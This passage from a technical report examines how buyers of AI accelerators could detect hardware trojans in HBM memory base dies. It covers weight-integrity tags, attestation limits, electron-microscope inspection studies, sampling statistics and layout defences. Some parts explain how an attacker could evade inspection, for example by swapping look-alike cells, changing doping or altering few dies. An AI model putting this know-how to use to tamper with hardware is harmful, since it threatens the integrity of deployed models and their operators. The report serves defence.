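This approach would address the software attacks that could rewrite HBM-PIM's programs, but not hardware trojans, which Choudhari and colleagues explicitly exclude from their threat model.

### What SecDDR assumes about memory chips

SecDDR falls between the two positions. It protects ordinary memory modules, which do not compute, against replayed data. The processor uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block, as an accelerator designer could do with NVHBM. A pad that changes with every transfer masks the tag on the bus, so an attacker cannot record a block and its tag and send them again later.

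SecDDR, a design by Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues, trusts only the chips that store the tags and hold its extra circuitry, typically one in nine on a module. The other chips can be malicious, because altered data would no longer match the tag. In simulations, SecDDR ran within 1% of the speed of encrypted memory without replay protection.

A dishonest manufacturer could tamper with all nine chips but still could not forge a tag for a new value, because only the processor has the key. It could return an old block with its old tag, but this kind of replay is of little use against weights, especially if the operator uses a new key for each model it loads. The processor's tag, which requires no trust in the memory, is therefore the most useful part of SecDDR for protecting weights.

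An HBM stack has no separate chip for check bits. Putting SecDDR's circuitry in the base die would require trusting that die, although a trojan there would still lack the processor's key.

| Design | What may be hostile | What it trusts in the memory | Does it cover a dishonest memory maker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecNDP | Bus and all memory, including trojans | Nothing | Yes, for linear calculations |
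| Riverside system | Bus and all memory, including faulty results | Nothing | Yes, for linear calculations |
| InvisiMem | Memory bus | Logic layer | No, by implication |
| PIM-Enclave | System software and memory bus | Bank, processor and access controls | No, by implication |
| YAVIN | System software, bus and memory controller | DRAM | No, because it trusts the DRAM |
| Memclave | Cloud provider's software and other customers | All memory hardware | No, explicitly |
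| SecDDR | Bus and most chips on the module | Chips that store the tags | Partly |

### Why attestation cannot rule out a trojan

Designs that trust the memory need some assurance that they are communicating with the right chip. SecDDR's attestation works as follows:

1. The memory manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and provides a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip uses the secret key to sign its messages to the processor.
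3. The processor checks the signature against the certificate, and the two agree on a key for later communication.

A programmable device can also sign a hash of its firmware, which the operator compares with an approved value.

As with NVIDIA's GPUs, a chip with a trojan would still pass attestation. The signature shows only that the chip has a key from the manufacturer, and the hash covers only the firmware, which the chip can read as data, not the transistors or wiring. A malicious chip could even sign the approved hash while running different firmware.

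YAVIN derives its key from random differences between DRAM cells, which are very hard to copy. This makes counterfeiting harder, but a chip with a trojan has such differences too, and the manufacturer would register them as usual. Attestation can therefore expose a chip that someone swapped in after registration, but not a trojan that was already in the registered chip.

Memclave's attestation covers even less of the hardware. UPMEM modules have no built-in identity, so a separate security chip in the server signs a record of the trusted software. Choudhari and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not prove silicon genuineness".

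### Methods for HBM-PIM and custom base dies

For HBM-PIM as Samsung built it, Freivalds' check with a tolerance is the most practical of these defences against a dishonest maker. The accelerator could run it in software without any change to the memory. It would catch large errors in every calculation, which is much better than occasionally reading the weights back, but it could miss small changes.

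Processing elements in a custom base die could allow an exact check, because their design is still open and they could avoid rounding by multiplying 8-bit integers and keeping 32-bit sums. For a model with 70 billion weights in matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, the check would need about 17 million multiplications per token, compared with 70 billion for the model itself. The check's multiplications involve larger numbers, but the amount of computation still looks manageable. The accelerator would also have to read the tags, which would take up about 0.2% as much space as the weights.

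Tags for public weights would work best at this scale, because also hiding the weights would quadruple their size in memory. Few operators could spare that much HBM, whose capacity already determines how many GPUs a model needs. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and colleagues suggest extending their method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but have tested it only on smaller tasks.

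A base die that only stores and delivers weights needs a simpler check. In *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022), the accelerator computes one authentication tag for a whole layer instead of one for every 64-byte block. This works because a neural network reads all of a layer's data in a predictable pattern. In simulations with small image classifiers, the design was 16% faster than its closest competitor.

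Language models suit this approach because their weights stay fixed, though a mixture-of-experts model would need a separate tag for each expert. The accelerator cannot finish the check until it has read the whole layer, so it must be able to discard results it has already computed. A failed check does not show which block was wrong, but the accelerator could still use ordinary error codes to find accidental faults.

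The checks against a dishonest memory maker all rely on a trustworthy processor or accelerator. That is reasonable when Samsung is the suspected attacker and another company designs and makes the accelerator. It is less reasonable when the suspect is TSMC, which makes both the GPU and the base die in some NVIDIA packages, because an attacker at the foundry could alter weights in the base die and disable the check in the GPU.

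## How a buyer could inspect a base die

A buyer could cut open a sample of base dies and compare the circuits with the reference layout, instead of checking everything the memory returns. Researchers showed in 2023 that this works well on chips from older manufacturing processes. But nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an HBM base die, and the buyer of a standard stack normally has no reference layout.

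### The 2023 imaging study

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips made on processes from 90 to 28 nm. A red team made ten small changes to each chip's layout files because nobody can add gates to a finished chip, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. Each chip then differed from its altered layout as if a foundry had tampered with it. A blue team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

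The changes involved standard cells, the ready-made gates that design software assembles into a circuit. On each chip, four changes imitated a foundry adding a cell where the layout had only filler, and six imitated a foundry replacing one cell with another.

The blue team worked as follows:

1. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until they reached the lowest layer of circuitry.
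2. They photographed this layer with a scanning electron microscope. The 65 nm chip took 4,225 images.
3. They joined the images and aligned them with the layout, which gave every cell in the picture a label.
4. Where the layout had filler, software looked for vias, small vertical contacts that appear as bright dots in working cells.
5. Elsewhere, software compared each cell with a reference picture of a cell with the same label.

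| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
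| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells.

These results are encouraging for detecting trojans like the published memory trojans, which add whole circuits. The blue team found every added cell, and an inspector needs to find only one cell of a trojan to become suspicious. But the method involves photographing only the lowest layer, so it would presumably miss a change made only in the wiring above.

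A base die is also much larger than the areas photographed in the study. At the speed achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about 156 days to photograph 100 mm². An inspector could save time by using several microscopes, or by photographing areas of passive routing at lower resolution, since those areas only need to be checked for the presence of transistors.

### Replaced cells that look identical

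The three misses could have been due to poor images or to cells that really do look alike. To find out, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same pictures. It averaged the via positions over up to 50 examples of each cell type, which removed most of the noise. It then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions.

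Their similarity score is the share of vias that match. For example, if two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 12/16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells found by the new method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
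| False alarms for replaced cells | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed, so better software was enough in those cases. Its only poor result was its false alarms at 65 nm, where it mistook bright spots in the images for vias.

However, the red team chose its replacements at random. A skilled attacker would choose a pair with identical via patterns, which neither method can reliably tell apart. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s.

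Dorschel and colleagues used these pairs to design a trojan for a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm layout, or three in a 65 nm layout, gave every program the highest level of access and required no new wiring. The researchers did not manufacture the chips.

This trojan has no trigger, so the processor would fail any test of its access controls. The researchers acknowledge that adding a trigger would take many more swaps. The same problem would limit an attack on weights, because a permanently inverted data wire in a base die would corrupt everything it carried, and the die would fail its first factory test.

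A chip's designer can prevent these swaps by banning the cells involved. Banning the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs increased the processor's area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert a banned cell, but it would look different from the cell it replaced.

An attacker could also alter the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without changing any shapes. Special microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that inspecting a whole die this way would be expensive and difficult.

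### Base dies at 12, 4 and 3 nm

SK hynix's HBM4 base die is made on a 12 nm process, Samsung's is made on a 4 nm process, and some custom dies will use 3 nm. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike at such sizes because their layouts become more regular. The evidence is weak, since average similarity barely changed from 90 to 40 nm and the study included only one 28 nm library.

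Laboratories can photograph chips this small. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark, TSMC 3nm) Process Analysis* (2026) uses electron microscopes to document the structure and materials of a 3 nm chip. But nobody appears to have published a check of millions of cells against a layout at 12 nm or below.

The number of false alarms might stay manageable. If the newer method had the same false-alarm rate on a base die as it did at 28 nm, a die with ten million cells would produce about 620 false alarms for replaced cells. An analyst who spent a minute on each could review them in about ten hours.

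X-rays may eventually help because they penetrate much deeper than electrons and so can map several layers at once. A Swiss group reached a resolution of 4 nm in 2024, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, but the sample was a piece less than five micrometres wide cut from a chip. A related method that needs no cutting reached 18.9 nm on a chip made with a 16 nm process.

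*Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*, a Tom's Hardware article, describes the technique as non-destructive with 4 nm resolution, which seems to merge these two results. The group's X-rays come from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, so the technique is not yet practical for a buyer checking many base dies.

### A die bonded under a memory stack

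The memory maker can examine base dies before stacking them. A buyer receives the finished stack, often already mounted beside an accelerator. To inspect the base die, the buyer would have to remove the stack from the package and grind away the core dies or the material underneath. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2016) notes that removing bonded layers harms the chip's normal function, so the buyer can't use a stack after inspecting it this way.

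Buyers who want to check the memory maker should choose finished stacks at random from their own deliveries. Asking the maker for loose base dies would be easier, but a dishonest maker could supply Trojan-free ones.

### Who holds the reference layout

The blue team could label each cell only because it had the layout. Without the layout, an inspector can still compare several dies, which would expose a trojan present in only some of them. If every die has the same trojan, they will all match. The inspector would then have to reconstruct the circuit from the images and work out what each part does, which is much harder than looking for differences.

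The holder of the layout therefore largely determines whose tampering an inspection can expose:

| Base die | Who holds the layout | Tampering a comparison could expose | Tampering it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK hynix HBM4 | SK hynix, and TSMC as the foundry | Changes by TSMC | A trojan in SK hynix's design |
| Samsung HBM4 | Samsung | Changes by dishonest factory staff | A trojan in Samsung's design |
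| Micron HBM4 | Micron | Changes by dishonest factory staff | A trojan in Micron's design |
| NVIDIA's NVHBM | NVIDIA for the controller, unclear for the rest | Changes to the controller by the foundry or memory maker | A trojan in NVIDIA's design |

Amazon or another NVHBM customer could check the controller only if NVIDIA shared its layout.

Memory makers have commercial reasons to keep their layouts secret, but an inspector doesn't need the full layout. The 2023 researchers published reduced layouts with their images. A memory maker could similarly give an independent laboratory the position of every cell and a code for its type, without the wiring. The laboratory could then check the foundry's work, but it couldn't tell whether the design itself already contained a Trojan.

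The layout used for comparison must also be unaltered. Someone who altered the file on its way to the foundry might also alter the archived copy, and the chip would then match it. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticated file transfers, strict access controls and traceable records of every change, which would make this harder.

### How many dies to open

Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction f of all dies, and that opening an altered die always reveals the trojan. If the buyer opens n dies chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one altered die is

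P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows how many dies the buyer must open for a 99% chance of success.

| Share of dies altered | Dies to open |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

The first row applies to a trojan in the design or in a mask, one of the patterned plates a foundry uses to print every copy of a chip. Inspecting one die is enough in this case. But a mask often prints several dies at once, so a careful attacker might alter only one of, say, six positions. That would lower f to 17%, and inspecting 26 dies would be enough.

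Altering a much smaller share of the dies is harder for the foundry, because it would need a second version of at least one mask and would have to process some wafers separately. A wafer holds roughly 600 dies of 100 mm², so one altered wafer among a million dies gives f = 0.06%. The buyer would then have to open about 7,700 dies.

In a small batch, the formula overstates the number slightly, because each opened die leaves fewer to choose from. If a batch of N dies contains a altered ones and the buyer opens t, then approximately

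P = 1 − (1 − t/N)ᵃ

The buyer would have to destroy about 9% of the batch if 50 dies in 100,000 were altered, 60% if five in 10,000 were, and 99% if one in 10,000 was. In *TPAD*, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) give 8%, 58% and 99% for the same cases and conclude that destructive inspection works only when the attacker has altered many chips.

Inspection works best against attackers who use custom dies. An attacker can target a single customer by putting a trojan in every die made for that customer, but the customer then needs to open only one die to look for it. An attacker who alters only a few stacks in a large delivery is much harder to catch, though each of those stacks would hold only a small part of a model.

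Opening more dies doesn't help if the images can't show the change, as when one cell is swapped for another that looks identical. It also wouldn't reveal misuse of a legitimate repair or test function, because such misuse leaves the circuitry unchanged.

### Factory tests and the stack's test port

Electrical tests leave the stack intact, so they can cover every unit. According to Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM*, memory makers already test every layer, including the base die, often several times, because one faulty stack can ruin an expensive module. These tests are designed to detect manufacturing defects, and a stack with a dormant trojan passes them because its outputs are still correct.

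Buyers have less access to the base die than the factory does. Synopsys notes that the wires between an accelerator and its HBM lie inside the package, where testers can't probe them. Testers can instead use the stack's test port, which Cadence says can check connections, generate test patterns and read back the results.

However, the port was built to find broken wires, and its commands and results pass through the base die. A trojan there could stay inactive whenever the test mode was on. If the buyer designed the test engine, they could at least choose unusual patterns, but the engine would sit on the same suspect die.

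### Measuring power consumption

A trojan uses some electricity, so measurements of power or timing might expose it even when every output is correct. Trippel and colleagues explain the usual reasoning that a trojan with a complex trigger should be large enough to measure, and one with a simple trigger should fire during ordinary tests. They point out that A2, a trojan demonstrated in 2016, escapes both methods because its analogue trigger is small but very unlikely to fire by accident.

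Stacks make such measurements noisier. Zhang and Yu, in *FTAI*, simulated a three-layer chip in which one layer contained the trojan's trigger and another its payload, so the trojan could work only in the assembled stack. Comparing the chip's current over time with that of a clean model detected the trojan in 61.9% of cases, while looking for unexpected frequencies in the current detected it every time.

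The perfect score comes from only 21 simulated cases, covering three sizes of trojan and seven variations in manufacturing. More importantly, the simulations used inputs that activated the trojan. The method looks for a frequency that the trojan produces while it runs, which a dormant trojan might not produce. The method also needs a detailed model of the clean chip, which a buyer without the design would not have.

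### Designing a die that is harder to alter

The designer can take precautions before sending the layout to a foundry. These mostly depend on the designer being honest, so they could protect SK hynix from TSMC but would not protect a buyer from SK hynix.

*Built-in checks.* TPAD, developed at Stanford, adds circuits that predict check bits for the chip's outputs and compare them with the actual outputs. The owner sets switches after manufacture to choose the code that generates the check bits, so the foundry cannot prepare a trojan that matches it. For memory, the check bits depend on both the data and the address, so the check also detects a correct value read from the wrong address.

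With r check bits, a random change goes undetected with probability 2⁻ʳ, so three bits catch 87.5% of random changes and eight bits catch 99.6%. Unlike an inspection, the checks continue while the chip is in use, so they can catch a dormant trojan when it activates.

TPAD's overhead depends on the circuit. It increased the area of a signal-processing circuit by 7.4%, but it increased a general-purpose processor's area by 114 to 165% and its power consumption by 34 to 61%. A base die made on an advanced process may have room for the extra circuitry, but the extra power would add heat beneath a memory stack that is already hot.

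A designer can pack a layout tightly to leave no room for extra gates. Trippel and colleagues explain that filling the whole transistor layer in a way that reveals tampering isn't feasible because the filler's own wiring gets in the way, so designers concentrate on the areas around important wires. The more effective defences Trippel's team tested still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a trojan.

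*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a later contest, in which four teams with 23 designers in total defended 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the best-optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. A base die would probably be harder to fill than these chips, because its size depends on the core dies above it and its important wires run across much of its area.

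In *split manufacturing*, one foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds most of the wiring. The first foundry sees unconnected gates, so it has trouble finding the right place for a trojan. Wu and colleagues note that split manufacturing does not detect a trojan if the foundry inserts one anyway. A memory maker would also need a second foundry that could finish the first one's wafers.

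Stacked chips can be split differently, with separate suppliers making complete layers. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, find that splitting a design across more chips hides it better but costs more. They also warn that each additional supplier gives another opportunity to insert a trojan.

One proposal is to move the security circuits into the interposer, which a trusted factory could make on an older process. The interposer would then monitor all traffic between the chips and the memory. Gu, Li and colleagues cite estimates of how adding transistors to the interposer would affect manufacturing yield. At the highest defect rate considered, 94.1% of interposers without transistors would work, compared with 92.4% if transistors covered a tenth of the area and 61.5% if they covered all of it.

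A small monitoring circuit in the interposer therefore seems feasible. It could block forbidden accesses, but it would have trouble protecting weights because an altered weight looks like any other number. To recognise one, the interposer would need secret-key tags like those an accelerator could check itself.

Halder and Ray suggest regularly changing the routes that data take through a stack, so that a trojan cannot rely on a fixed pattern. This could make it harder for the trojan to find and replace particular weights, but it would do little against random corruption, which works on any route.
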